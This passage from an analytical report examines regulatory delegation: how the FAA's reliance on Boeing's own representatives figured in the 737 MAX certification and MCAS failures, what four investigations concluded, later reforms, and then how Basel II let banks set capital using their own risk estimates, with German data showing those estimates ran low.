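But Boeing took the four-second figure from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming and how to respond. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported the figure, and cited a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event. The problem was therefore partly in the FAA's own guidance. An FAA engineer who applied it might well have accepted the same assumption, so keeping the work inside the agency would not necessarily have corrected it.

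### From the first design to the crashes

Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots seldom fly. In June 2013, employees agreed to describe it as an addition to the existing speed trim system. According to the minutes, emphasising MCAS as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan, and the House committee staff found no evidence that the representative told the FAA about it. Boeing did present MCAS to the agency as a modification of speed trim, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*.

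In 2015 a representative asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the single sensor.

Flight tests then showed that the MAX behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed. On March 30, 2016, the programme's general manager and chief engineer approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

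Boeing did not redo its safety assessment for the stronger version of the software. The assessment covered revision C of the software requirements. Boeing added the low-speed values in revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. Boeing had reasoned that a change at low speed needed no new assessment because high speed was the critical case.

A separate Boeing analysis of combined failures across the whole aircraft had a similar gap. Its worst case was the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor while the other gave a false reading. Boeing already counted that case as catastrophic, so it didn't update the analysis when it added MCAS, and it never evaluated a false reading from one sensor alone. The European regulator had recommended that Boeing submit this analysis for certification, but Boeing kept it internal.

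During a test flight in June 2016, MCAS worked against a pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft. A representative raised concerns about this and about false sensor readings, but Boeing colleagues, mainly test pilots, discounted them. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, but acknowledged that a pilot who fought MCAS could over time end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. Boeing assumed in its analysis that the crew would fully correct the aircraft after each activation, which would make repeated activations no worse than one.

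The FAA at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself, but late in the process it delegated the final approval to Boeing, as Insurance Journal (2020) reported. The FAA certified the 737 MAX on March 8, 2017.

On October 28, 2018, a mechanic in Bali replaced a sensor on a Lion Air MAX with a refurbished one that gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down on the next flight. An extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain's maintenance entry didn't mention the switches. The next day MCAS activated more than 20 times against a different crew, and the aircraft crashed about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. In Ethiopia, MCAS activated four times during a six-minute flight that ended in a crash, killing 157 people. The failure was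 survivable, but only one of the three crews survived it, with the extra pilot's help. The FAA grounded the MAX in the United States three days after the second crash.

The FAA (2022) later listed, among the safety issues it had to resolve, MCAS's reliance on one sensor, its repeated commands and its authority over the stabiliser. According to a company statement in AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data FAA* (2020), Boeing changed the software so that one sensor could no longer activate MCAS and the system could no longer activate repeatedly.

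### What the four investigations concluded

The investigators had different instructions, which explains part of their disagreement.

| Investigation | Mandate and method | On the MAX | On delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Authorities Technical Review, October 2019 | Review certification of the flight controls for the FAA; briefings and two weeks with Boeing's documents | The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's proposals independently | Extensive delegation can be safe if the FAA stays engaged |
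| Special Committee, January 2020 | Suggest improvements without finding fault; interviews and briefings | The FAA and Boeing followed the process | "Appropriate and effective"; the FAA should keep it |
| Department of Transportation OIG, June 2020 and February 2021 | Audit the FAA at the request of the secretary and members of Congress | The FAA and Boeing followed the process, but the FAA misunderstood MCAS | The structure of Boeing's unit does not ensure independence |
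| House committee majority staff, September 2020 | Investigate for Congress; about 600,000 pages of records, two dozen interviews and whistleblowers | Boeing withheld crucial information, and FAA oversight was grossly insufficient | Excessive delegation eroded oversight |

The Special Committee judged delegation more favorably than the other reviews did, but it had the weakest means of testing how well delegation worked. It called its approach "collaborative, not investigatory", and its remit excluded the accidents and technical evaluation of software. Much of its evidence came from FAA staff, Boeing engineers and trade associations, who had reasons to defend the system. The collaborative approach probably encouraged people to speak freely, as the committee believed, and it suits a search for improvements. But the committee's approval of delegation is weak evidence against the findings of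 investigators who had read Boeing's internal messages.

The committee also pointed to the fall in deaths on US airlines, from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal year 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. But 1996 was an unusually bad year, in which two crashes killed 340 people. The figures also leave out both MAX crashes, because the aircraft, though certified by the FAA, belonged to foreign airlines. And they don't separate the effect of delegation from the effects of better technology, training and procedures, all of which the committee credits.

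The House staff had far more evidence about Boeing, but they worked for one party's members and wrote in a prosecutorial tone. Their documents are more persuasive than some of their inferences. For instance, they argued that two crashes of an aircraft that complied with the rules were "clear evidence" of a fundamentally flawed system. In a statement from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021), its chair, Peter DeFazio, likewise called the approval of the MAX a "fundamental indictment" of the certification process. The crashes and the approval are not enough to show this, since even a good process will sometimes approve a bad design.

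The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG), the department's internal watchdog, took a position between these two. It first published a timeline without recommendations. Its later audit, *Weaknesses FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight 737 MAX*, agreed with the Special Committee that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but also found that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. The FAA accepted all of the audit's 14 recommendations.

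The Special Committee was reassured that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process. This could equally be a reason for concern, because a failure within the rules can happen again without anyone breaking them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review took roughly this view, warning that complying with every rule does not guarantee that a complex aircraft is safe. Some of the Boeing engineers it interviewed described their work as meeting individual requirements, without necessarily appreciating the safety reasons behind them.

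### Why the FAA missed the danger

*Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reported that FAA test pilots knew about the change to MCAS but key certification staff did not understand it, and that the agency relied on Boeing to identify which changes were significant. One explanation, common in news coverage, is that the FAA did not know enough. *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (PBS, 2019) said the agency "lacked the expertise" to understand MCAS. The FAA did have few specialists in human factors, who are the people most likely to question a four-second response.

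The Joint Authorities Technical Review reached a similar conclusion from the documents. Boeing had spread its description of MCAS over several submissions, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737, and had briefed separate groups within the FAA. Some submissions never described the low-speed version. The reviewers believed that if FAA technical staff had known the details, they would probably have demanded an issue paper, because MCAS used the stabiliser in a new way, to change how the control column felt to the pilot. This formal document, in which the FAA and a manufacturer work through an unusual question, would probably have exposed the danger that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise and lower the nose. If the reviewers were right, the FAA mainly lacked data, and more engineers with the same documents might also have missed the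 problem.

Boeing's 2013 plan to play down MCAS is direct evidence of intent to conceal, at least about costs and training. Boeing also gave the FAA no certification documents on the stronger version of MCAS, according to AIN's report on the inspector general's findings. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of the two pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

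Other facts fit the view that Boeing's failure was less deliberate. FAA pilots tested MCAS in certification flights. Boeing's engineers did not regard the software as novel, partly because a military tanker based on the Boeing 767 already had a version of it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review disagreed because it considered the differences between the two versions important. The programme's chief engineer, Michael Teal, told House staff that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted so slowly. He had relied on engineers who did not report to him. If his account is accurate, Boeing failed to pass what some of its staff knew to the person who approved the design. Delegation models usually leave out this possibility because they treat the firm as a single well-informed agent.

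Commercial pressure helps explain why Boeing played down MCAS in particular. Under a December 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing had to cut at least $1 million from the price of each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so such a requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Avoiding simulator training was a "design objective" of the programme, and Boeing recognised early on that MCAS put that objective at risk. In 2013 managers rejected another safety feature, a computed airspeed to check against the measured one, partly because it too might have led to simulator training.

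The cost of parts explains little. The aircraft already had a second sensor, and Boeing later fixed the problem largely by changing the software. Drawing attention to MCAS could have delayed the programme, required further analysis and lost Boeing the exemption from simulator training. This agrees with the theoretical prediction that a firm's judgement will be most biased where an error in its favour is worth most, but it is only one case. Commercial pressure also acted on the whole programme, most of which did not fail, so it cannot have caused the failure by itself.

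The House staff raised a different possibility, that the FAA's specialists understood the risks but their managers overruled them. The House staff documented two disputes in which managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts, one over the MAX's rudder cables and the other over lightning protection on the 787. If this is common, a larger and better-trained FAA staff would not help much, because the agency already had experts and managers overruled them. Specialists would need protection from their managers, or a right to have someone outside the chain of command review the decision.

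But neither dispute concerned MCAS. The House staff described no FAA specialist who identified the danger of MCAS and was overruled by a manager, and one is unlikely to have existed, given how little the certification staff knew. That lack of knowledge also weakens the House staff's use of the crashes as evidence of regulatory capture. The two disputes may support that charge, but officials who don't know about a danger can't favor the industry over the public in dealing with it.

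Boeing employees who served as the FAA's representatives asked about the single sensor in 2015 and about repeated activation in 2016, two of the faults that later brought the aircraft down. Their colleagues dissuaded or ignored them, and the representative who raised the 2016 concerns did not inform the FAA. House staff acknowledged that not every failure to inform the FAA broke a rule. The arrangement relied on people with the right knowledge, but it didn't oblige them to pass on their doubts, and it gave them reasons not to. Staff surveys found that pressure on representatives was a wider problem at Boeing.

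The most plausible account combines these explanations. Boeing had a financial reason to make MCAS look minor, and the FAA depended on Boeing to identify major changes. The agency therefore delegated approval of a system whose final form its certification staff did not understand. Specialists would have helped only if they had received a full description of the redesign. Requiring manufacturers to report every change to a flight control system, and every internal safety objection to it, would have addressed the failure more directly. Such a rule would not address the separate problem of managers overruling specialists.

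### What one failure can prove about delegation

The MAX case shows that delegation can be unsafe even when the regulator can take the work back. The FAA had that power throughout, but to use it, officials needed to know that MCAS had changed and that a representative had doubts, and the people who knew this worked for Boeing. The agency had also kept MCAS under its own review for several years without finding the flaw. The Special Committee mentions this review in the FAA's defence, but it also shows that formally keeping a task is not enough.

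The flaw lay in delegated work, but this is little evidence that Boeing's representatives were less reliable than FAA staff, because they did 87 percent of the work. Assuming all parts of the work were equally risky, they would account for 87 percent of mistakes if they were as reliable as FAA staff, and 93 percent (1.74 divided by 1.87) if they made mistakes twice as often. One mistake is hardly enough to tell these possibilities apart, and the second crash adds almost nothing because it came from the same design error.

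The better evidence is investigators' finding that representatives had relevant doubts that the FAA did not hear. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would likely have led to a safer design. Its members were experts and gave specific reasons, but they already knew which system had failed. In 2016 the FAA's engineers would have had to pick MCAS out of 93 plans, when Boeing was describing it as a modest extension of an old function. If the same 24 engineers had reviewed all 93 plans themselves, they would have had less time for each one and might have caught this error while missing others. Delegation with better disclosure, or a much larger FAA office, might have worked better than either arrangement.

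The case also cannot settle whether delegation in general makes aircraft less safe. Most aviation authorities delegate, and the members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not ask the FAA to stop. But they noticed that the FAA did not seem to commonly let a company's unit accept certification plans, as it did on the MAX. The House staff examined only Boeing's unit, so they could not say whether representatives at other manufacturers also keep their doubts from the FAA.

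## Audits, staff surveys and the longer record of aviation delegation

Manufacturers' employees have helped to approve many aircraft designs, including the 737 MAX, and auditors and outside experts had been examining this arrangement for decades before the crashes.

### From the 1920s to ODA

The US government has let private individuals do some of its aviation safety work since the 1920s, according to FAA testimony. Congress has repeatedly expanded the practice since it created the FAA in 1958. Delegation to organisations began in 1956, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general (DOT OIG, 2015). The FAA created ODA in 2005 to bring these organisations under one set of rules, and required all of them to join by November 2009.

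ODA changed who appointed the representatives. Previously a manufacturer usually nominated them, and an FAA regional director appointed them after checking their qualifications. Under ODA the FAA authorises the company, and an experienced company like Boeing can appoint its own representatives with little FAA involvement. Former Boeing representatives said in The Daily Herald's *Boeing pressured FAA-authorized engineers on safety issues* (2019) that this change, and the loss of regular contact with the FAA, had removed their protection.

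Flying became much safer over the same years. Deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights fell by 95 percent in the 20 years before 2018, according to FAA figures that the Senate Commerce Committee cites. US airlines flew 10.5 to 11 million flights a year from 2010 to 2018, and one passenger died in an accident during that whole period. The acting head of the FAA, Dan Elwell, emphasized this record in May 2019, two months after the second MAX crash.

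### Why the fall in deaths does not vindicate delegation

Most accidents have little to do with the design of the aircraft. Mead (1993), in *Aircraft Certification*, told Congress that accidents around the world damaged 173 airliners beyond economic repair from 1983 to 1992. Investigators had officially identified the cause in 122 cases. Flight crew errors caused 84 of those, or 69 percent, and failures of the aircraft's design, systems or structure caused 16, or 13 percent.

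If those shares are typical, perfect certification would have prevented only about 13 percent of accidents, so nearly all of a 95 percent fall must have come from something else. The trend could also hide harm from delegation. If delegation had doubled the number of design failures, total accidents would have been 13 percent higher than otherwise, and a 95 percent fall would have become a fall of about 94 percent, a difference nobody would have noticed. The 13 percent is probably an underestimate, since a bad design can make crew errors more likely, as MCAS did, but even with a share twice as large, the effect on the trend would be barely visible.

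Airliners fly for decades, so many in service in the 2010s had received approval before ODA existed. The few designs that Boeing developed under ODA are a better test. The House Transportation Committee's majority staff name two, the 787 and the 737 MAX, and regulators grounded both. The 787's new lithium batteries caught fire on two aircraft in January 2013, which kept the fleet on the ground for three and a half months. US accident investigators concluded that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA had failed to notice. This record looks much worse than the airline death figures, but the House staff chose these two aircraft because of their problems, and acknowledged that ODA did not explain all of them.

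The long record sets a limit on how bad delegation can be. The FAA delegated 95 percent of the certification activities for the Boeing 747-400, which it approved in 1989, and by 1993 no 747-400 had been lost. There were 16 design-related losses in ten years, and there would have been far more if company representatives routinely passed dangerous designs. Mead credited the manufacturers' expertise and commitment to safety, and found it unclear how much FAA staff added.

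### The warnings of 1980 and 1993

Doubts about the FAA's expertise long predate the MAX. After a crash in 1979 killed 273 people, the transportation secretary set up an expert committee under the National Academy of Sciences. Its 1980 report, *Improving Aircraft Safety*, found that industry engineers were more competent and more up to date than the FAA's. Some gap was unavoidable, because Boeing expected to have about 4,000 engineers working on its new 767 at the peak, while the FAA's team for a new airliner had 20 to 30 people, most of whom had other duties. But the committee also found that FAA staff gave most documents only a cursory review and seldom asked whether a rule still suited the design they were reviewing.

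The committee still called the system of company representatives "indispensable". It recognised their conflict of interest and gave four reasons for trusting them anyway:

- Engineers want to keep a reputation for integrity.
- The company needs a safe product and would do most of the same checks for itself.
- FAA staff supervise the representatives.
- The FAA keeps the most critical decisions, including every analysis of what happens when something fails and every test proposal.

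So the endorsement was conditional, and the FAA soon stopped meeting the last condition. *Aircraft Certification* (1993), a report by GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that FAA staff no longer approved test plans or analyses of hypothetical failures. Each FAA specialist also had more representatives to supervise, with 11 in 1992 compared to about 3 in 1980. Over that period, the number of representatives working on new airliners rose from 299 to 1,287, while the number of FAA engineers and test pilots responsible for those designs rose from 89 to 117.

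The FAA is supposed to delegate routine work and keep new work for itself, but Mead described the reverse. An internal FAA study found that the agency's engineers had not understood the 747-400's flight management system, which handles navigation and monitors other systems, so they delegated approval of all of it to Boeing's representatives. They knew so little about ten other systems, including the brakes, that they delegated key analyses they had kept for themselves on earlier aircraft. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a regulator who delegates learns less. Here the FAA also delegated because it knew less, so delegation and lack of knowledge could each make the other worse.

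The agency was doing little to catch up. One of the 12 engineers in Seattle and Los Angeles who approved aircraft software had attended a software-related course between fiscal years 1990 and 1992. In the Seattle branch that certified electrical, mechanical and software systems, the share of engineers with at least six years' FAA certification experience fell from 58 percent in 1987 to about 17 percent in 1993. The FAA had identified a need for 23 in-house technical experts but had authorised 11 posts and filled 8.

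By 1996 the FAA had responded to the criticism by issuing guidance on which functions its own staff must carry out, drawing up training plans and hiring two more experts, and GAO marked its recommendations as implemented. But in a 2015 audit, the inspector general found that the FAA still had no thorough way to work out how many people it needed to oversee ODA, and that its checks often turned up paperwork errors instead of safety risks. Manufacturers made a similar complaint in a consultants' draft that the FAA (2023) released, saying the agency had become more process-oriented than risk-based under ODA. Auditors and manufacturers want different things from the FAA, which makes their shared complaint more credible.

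None of this shows that less delegation would have prevented crashes. In May 1991 a Boeing 767 crashed in Thailand, killing 223 people, after a thrust reverser, a device for slowing an aircraft on landing, deployed in flight. Investigators found that nobody had used flight and wind tunnel tests to verify the assumptions about an in-flight deployment. The FAA had certified the 767 in 1982, when, by its staff's estimate, it delegated only 70 to 75 percent of certification work.

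### Where the 96 percent comes from

Critics of delegation often say that Boeing did 96 percent of its own certification work. The figure goes back at least to The New York Times' *Relaxed FAA oversight at the root of Boeing's 737 Max crisis* (2019), which attributed it to an unnamed agency official. The official was describing Boeing's share by 2018, a year after the FAA certified the MAX. The article does not explain what the percentage measures.

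The figure probably counts certification activities. The inspector general used FAA data to report a very similar number, finding that four US manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. A count of activities gives a routine test report the same weight as the safety analysis of a flight control system. It also doesn't measure the manufacturers' share of the effort. The FAA told The New York Times that its staff had put 110,000 hours into certifying the MAX.

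| Period | Share delegated | What the figure describes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s | 70–75% | Certification activities, as FAA staff estimated them | Mead |
| 1989 | 95% | Certification activities for the Boeing 747-400 | Mead |
| Before ODA | 39% | Boeing's delegation level | FAA consultants' draft |
| After ODA | 82% | Boeing's delegation level | FAA consultants' draft |
| November 2016 | 87% | 79 of 91 certification tasks for the 737 MAX | House Transportation Committee |
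| 2018 | 94% | Certification activities at four manufacturers | Inspector general, in the House Transportation Committee report |
| 2018 | 96% | Boeing's "own work" | The New York Times |

These numbers can't all measure the same thing, because Boeing's level of delegation could hardly have gone from 95 percent in 1989 to 39 percent before ODA and 82 percent after it. The consultants also found that delegation fell from 68 to 55 percent at Cessna. The case against ODA should therefore not rest on the percentage, which had reached 95 percent on at least one Boeing aircraft 16 years before ODA existed. ODA more clearly changed who appointed the representatives and how easily they could talk to the FAA.

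### What representatives and regulators reported

In November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing surveyed the members of its certification unit about undue pressure, and more than 520 took part. Of those who responded, 39 percent said they had experienced such pressure, four-fifths of them more than once. In their comments, they mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion over their dual role as the FAA's representatives and Boeing's experts. The House committee obtained the results from a whistleblower.

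People who had felt pressure may have been more likely to respond to the survey. If the unit already had the roughly 1,500 members that reviewers counted in 2019, and nobody who skipped the survey had felt any pressure, the true share would still be about 14 percent of its members, who make findings on the government's behalf. But the survey did not measure whether representatives gave in to the pressure they felt.

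By contrast, the FAA said in 2019 that it had received no reports of pressure to speed up the certification of the MAX. Boeing's then chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress that 97 percent of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. Knowing the procedure is evidently not enough to make people use it, so a regulator learns little from an absence of complaints.

The MITRE Corporation, a contractor, surveyed the FAA's aviation safety staff and produced a draft report in February 2020. Forty-three percent of respondents said the FAA did not delegate certification work appropriately. Among respondents from the Aircraft Certification Service, 54 percent said so, and 56 percent believed that outside influence on the agency was too strong and was affecting safety.

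There are two reasons to discount these answers. The draft came out less than a year after the second crash, when delegation was being widely criticized, and FAA staff have an interest in keeping work that might otherwise go to companies. But hindsight can't fully explain the answers, because three unions representing FAA staff warned the agency against relying on audits after certification in February 2017, before either crash. They argued that it "contradicts human nature" to assume a company facing large financial incentives will always make the right findings.

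Congress later ordered an outside review of Boeing. According to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office* page, the agency appointed a panel in January 2023 with members from NASA, labour unions, airlines, manufacturers and other groups, and the panel published its report on February 26, 2024. By then Boeing had reorganised its certification unit. The panel found that this gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere with representatives or retaliate against them, but that some opportunities remained, particularly where managers influenced pay and the order of furloughs. It also found a disconnect between senior management and other employees on safety culture.

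### What the 2020 Act changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on December 27, 2020. It kept delegation but addressed several weaknesses that investigators had found. Besides limiting the delegation of work that rests on unreviewed assumptions about pilots, it made three changes to the relationship between the FAA and manufacturers.

Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information even about work it has delegated. For any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, as MCAS could, they must disclose how it works and how it can fail. New members of an aircraft designer's certification unit need the FAA's approval, which partly restores the arrangement before ODA. It is now illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a representative's work for the FAA.

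Broderick reports in *How The Boeing 737 MAX Crashes Derailed A Century Of Delegation* that approvals are taking longer than ever, partly because of the Act. In 2026 the FAA approved two more versions of the 737 MAX, the small MAX 7 and, on October 20, the large MAX 10. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that the MAX 10 is the first commercial aircraft approved under the Act's full requirements. Its test programme included nearly 1,000 flights, and it has an enhanced angle-of-attack system. Boeing also has until October 2029 to give existing MAX aircraft a way to deal with false angle-of-attack readings.

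Boeing once expected to deliver the first MAX 10 in 2023 but now expects to deliver it in 2027, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). Technical problems caused some of that delay, so it is an imperfect measure of the burden the Act imposes. There is no evidence yet of the Act's benefits, because no airline has flown the aircraft.

### How Europe and Brazil do it

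European and Brazilian regulators rely on manufacturers too, but on a different legal basis. Winkeler, Andrade and Oliveira (2022), in *Analysis of the Organization Designation Authorization in Aircraft Certification*, explain that a Boeing representative acts under the FAA's authority and must follow its procedures. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) instead approves the company's design organisation, including its staff, its procedures and its system for checking its own work. The company then makes all compliance findings in its own name. EASA can accept them without further verification or investigate any of them, and it can suspend or revoke the company's approval. Brazil has a similar system, except that a manufacturer can obtain a type certificate without having an approved design organisation.

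European manufacturers therefore self-certify more than American ones, although their regulator delegates less. Winkeler and colleagues see advantages in this. A company that signs in its own name may feel more accountable than one that signs for the government. The European company must also verify all the evidence of compliance and include design and testing in its internal monitoring, whereas an ODA unit verifies only part of the evidence and audits only its own checks.

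The argument is plausible, but Winkeler and colleagues compare the systems' rules and don't show that aircraft from one system crash less often. That would be hard to show because so few accidents are design-related. The comparison does show that a regulator can use a manufacturer's knowledge without an American-style unit of deputised employees. It can instead examine how the company checks itself and hold it responsible for the outcome.

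### Boeing gets its certificates back

Whoever issues an airworthiness certificate inspects the individual aircraft and reviews its records. The FAA took back the job of issuing these certificates from Boeing for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of poor production quality. It left Boeing's unit in place for other work. In 2024 a panel came off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight, which drew attention to Boeing's factories again.

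That October, DOT OIG (2024) reported that the FAA did not use data to decide which parts of Boeing's production to audit and could not track whether the same violations recurred. The FAA had also set no criteria for returning the authority it had withdrawn. According to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024), the FAA had not enforced a requirement that Boeing report in detail on allegations of undue pressure.

Starting September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks issuing certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA (2025) explained that this would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly, where they could see problems that a final inspection might miss. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the agency then compared the results over eight months and found that Boeing's inspections and its own had produced comparable findings.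 On July 17, 2026, the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft, starting July 20.

This tests delegation better than anything in the crash investigations, because it compares company employees with the FAA inspectors who would otherwise have done the work. Aircraft that leave the same production line a week apart should be much alike, so alternating weeks between the two groups is a little like assigning aircraft at random. If Boeing's representatives had routinely approved aircraft with faults that FAA inspectors would have caught, their weeks should have produced noticeably fewer findings.

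The comparison is weaker evidence about rare faults. Suppose each side inspected 200 aircraft and one aircraft in 100 had a particular serious defect. Inspectors who caught every case would report about two, and inspectors who missed half would report about one, a difference that chance could easily produce. The comparison also can't reveal defects that both sides missed. And Boeing knew throughout that the FAA was comparing the results and would use them to decide whether to return Boeing's authority. This gave its representatives a strong reason to be careful, and they may be less careful when nobody is comparing results.

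Above all, the result concerns how aircraft are built, not how they are designed. An inspector at the end of the production line checks whether an aircraft matches a design the FAA has already approved. A MAX built exactly to the 2017 design would have passed whether the FAA or Boeing was inspecting that week, even though MCAS relied on a single sensor.

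## Loan records and model comparisons: Basel II

Bank regulators can check firms' judgements against later events far more easily than aviation regulators can, because a bank finds out within a year of estimating a borrower's risk whether the borrower defaulted. Several banks often lend to the same company, so researchers can also compare their estimates of that company's risk. Basel II gives banks a reason to underestimate risk, since a lower estimate usually lets them hold less capital.

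### Capital and risk weights

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders rather than from depositors or other lenders. A bank that makes €100 of loans with €92 of deposits and €8 of shareholders' money can lose up to €8 and still repay its depositors. Shareholders tend to want less capital, because borrowing more raises their returns in good years, while governments often protect depositors in bad ones. Regulators therefore set a minimum level of capital.

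The first Basel accord, in 1988, set minimum capital at 8 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets. It sorted assets into a few categories with fixed weights, such as 0 percent for cash, 50 percent for home mortgages and 100 percent for loans to companies. A €100 mortgage therefore required €4 of capital, and a €100 loan to any company required €8.

### Why regulators accepted banks' own estimates

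Basel II's designers wanted to fix the flat capital charge on loans to companies. If a bank lends to a solid manufacturer at 4 percent and a shaky one at 7 percent, the flat charge requires €8 of capital for every €100 lent to either. The shaky borrower will often earn shareholders a higher return on that capital. A bank could therefore take more risk without holding more capital, and had a reason to avoid its safest customers. A charge that rises with each borrower's risk removes that incentive.

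Regulators could not easily measure each borrower's risk themselves. Credit rating agencies covered few companies outside the bond market, and only 0.1 percent of the German firms that Behn and colleagues studied had an external rating. Banks had years of repayment records, their customers' accounts, and statistical models they already used to manage lending. According to *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013), regulators also hoped that preparing for the accord would improve banks' modelling and their communication with supervisors.

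Basel II offered banks two versions of the internal ratings-based approach (IRB). Under the "foundation" version, a bank estimated only the probability of default (PD) for the Basel Committee's formula. Under the "advanced" version, it also estimated other inputs, including how much it would lose in a default. A supervisor could approve a model only after the bank showed that it had used the model internally for at least three years, and the bank then had to validate the model every year.

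Building such models is expensive, so the committee calibrated the formula to require slightly less capital, on average, than the standard weights. A fall in required capital after a bank adopts IRB is therefore not in itself evidence that the bank misreported anything.

### The formula

The IRB formula estimates how much a bank would lose in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse, over and above its losses in an average year. For a loan to a large company, the capital required per euro lent is

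*K* = LGD × [*N*((*G*(PD) + √*R* × *G*(0.999)) / √(1 − *R*)) − PD] × (1 + (*M* − 2.5)*b*) / (1 − 1.5*b*)

- PD is the bank's one-year estimate for the borrower.
- LGD, the loss given default, is the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults. The foundation version fixes it at 45 percent for ordinary unsecured loans.
- *N*(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below *z*. *G* is the inverse of *N*, so *G*(0.999) is 3.09.
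- *R* measures how closely borrowers' fortunes follow the economy. The accord sets it at 0.12 + 0.12*e*^(−50 × PD), to within rounding, so it falls from 0.24 for the safest companies towards 0.12 for the riskiest.
- *M* is the loan's maturity in years.
- *b* determines how much maturity matters, and equals (0.11852 − 0.05478 ln PD)².

The expression inside *N* comes from a simple model of default. A company's fortunes over the year are √*R* times the state of the economy plus √(1 − *R*) times the company's own luck, both standard normal variables. The company defaults if the total falls below *G*(PD), which happens with probability PD. When the economy is at its one-in-a-thousand worst (−3.09), the company needs better luck to survive, and *N* gives its chance of defaulting in such a year. The formula then subtracts PD, because a bank should use interest and provisions to cover its average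 losses. The last factor raises the requirement for longer loans, whose borrowers have more time to deteriorate.

The table uses the example of a €100 unsecured loan with a loss given default of 45 percent and a maturity of 2.5 years. In the second column, the bank reports a probability of default (PD) that is one quarter lower.

| Step | PD of 0.38% | PD of 0.285% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation *R* | 0.219 | 0.224 |
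| Default rate in the very bad year | 8.33% | 6.97% |
| Loss beyond the average, per €100 | €3.58 | €3.01 |
| Maturity factor | 1.369 | 1.408 |
| Capital required | €4.89 | €4.24 |

The lower estimate saves the bank about 65 cents, or 13 percent of the requirement. On €10 billion of such loans it would save about €66 million. (Basel II also scaled the total up by 6 percent, which turns €4.89 into the €5.19 that Behn and colleagues give for the same loan.)

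Required capital rises most steeply with the probability of default (PD) among the safest borrowers. For each €100 lent, it is €2.37 at a PD of 0.1 percent, €4.89 at 0.38 percent and €7.39 at 1 percent. Each extra tenth of a percentage point adds about 90 cents between the first two PDs but only about 40 cents between the last two, so a bank gains most by slightly understating the risk of companies that already look safe.

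A bank doing this is also hard to catch. Among 1,000 companies with a true PD of 0.38 percent, about four should default in a year, while a bank that reports 0.285 percent is predicting about three. Even if defaults were independent, a supervisor would need nearly 17,000 company-years of data before the gap reached two standard errors. In practice defaults cluster in recessions, so the supervisor would need more.

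### One company, two sets of rules

German banks began using IRB in 2007. Behn and colleagues studied the results with the German central bank's credit register, which covers loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 applied to use their own models. These banks were mostly very large and held about half of the loans.

These banks moved to IRB one portfolio at a time, over a period of up to five years. Each portfolio, for example loans to mid-sized companies, had to wait for the supervisor to approve its model, and supervisors did not have the staff to examine every model at once. A bank could not move individual loans on their own, or move a portfolio back once it had switched. During this period, the same bank reported PDs that set its capital for approved portfolios and PDs that had no effect on its capital for portfolios still waiting.

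| Loans by the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | PD sets capital | PD does not yet set capital |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loan observations | 237,985 | 59,000 |
| Average reported PD | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Share that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average risk weight under the IRB formula | 49% | 59% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Estimates used to set capital requirements were about a third too low, while those not used for that purpose were about a fifth too high. The estimates used to set capital requirements were too low in each of the five years, which included a recession and a recovery, so the recession cannot explain the whole error.

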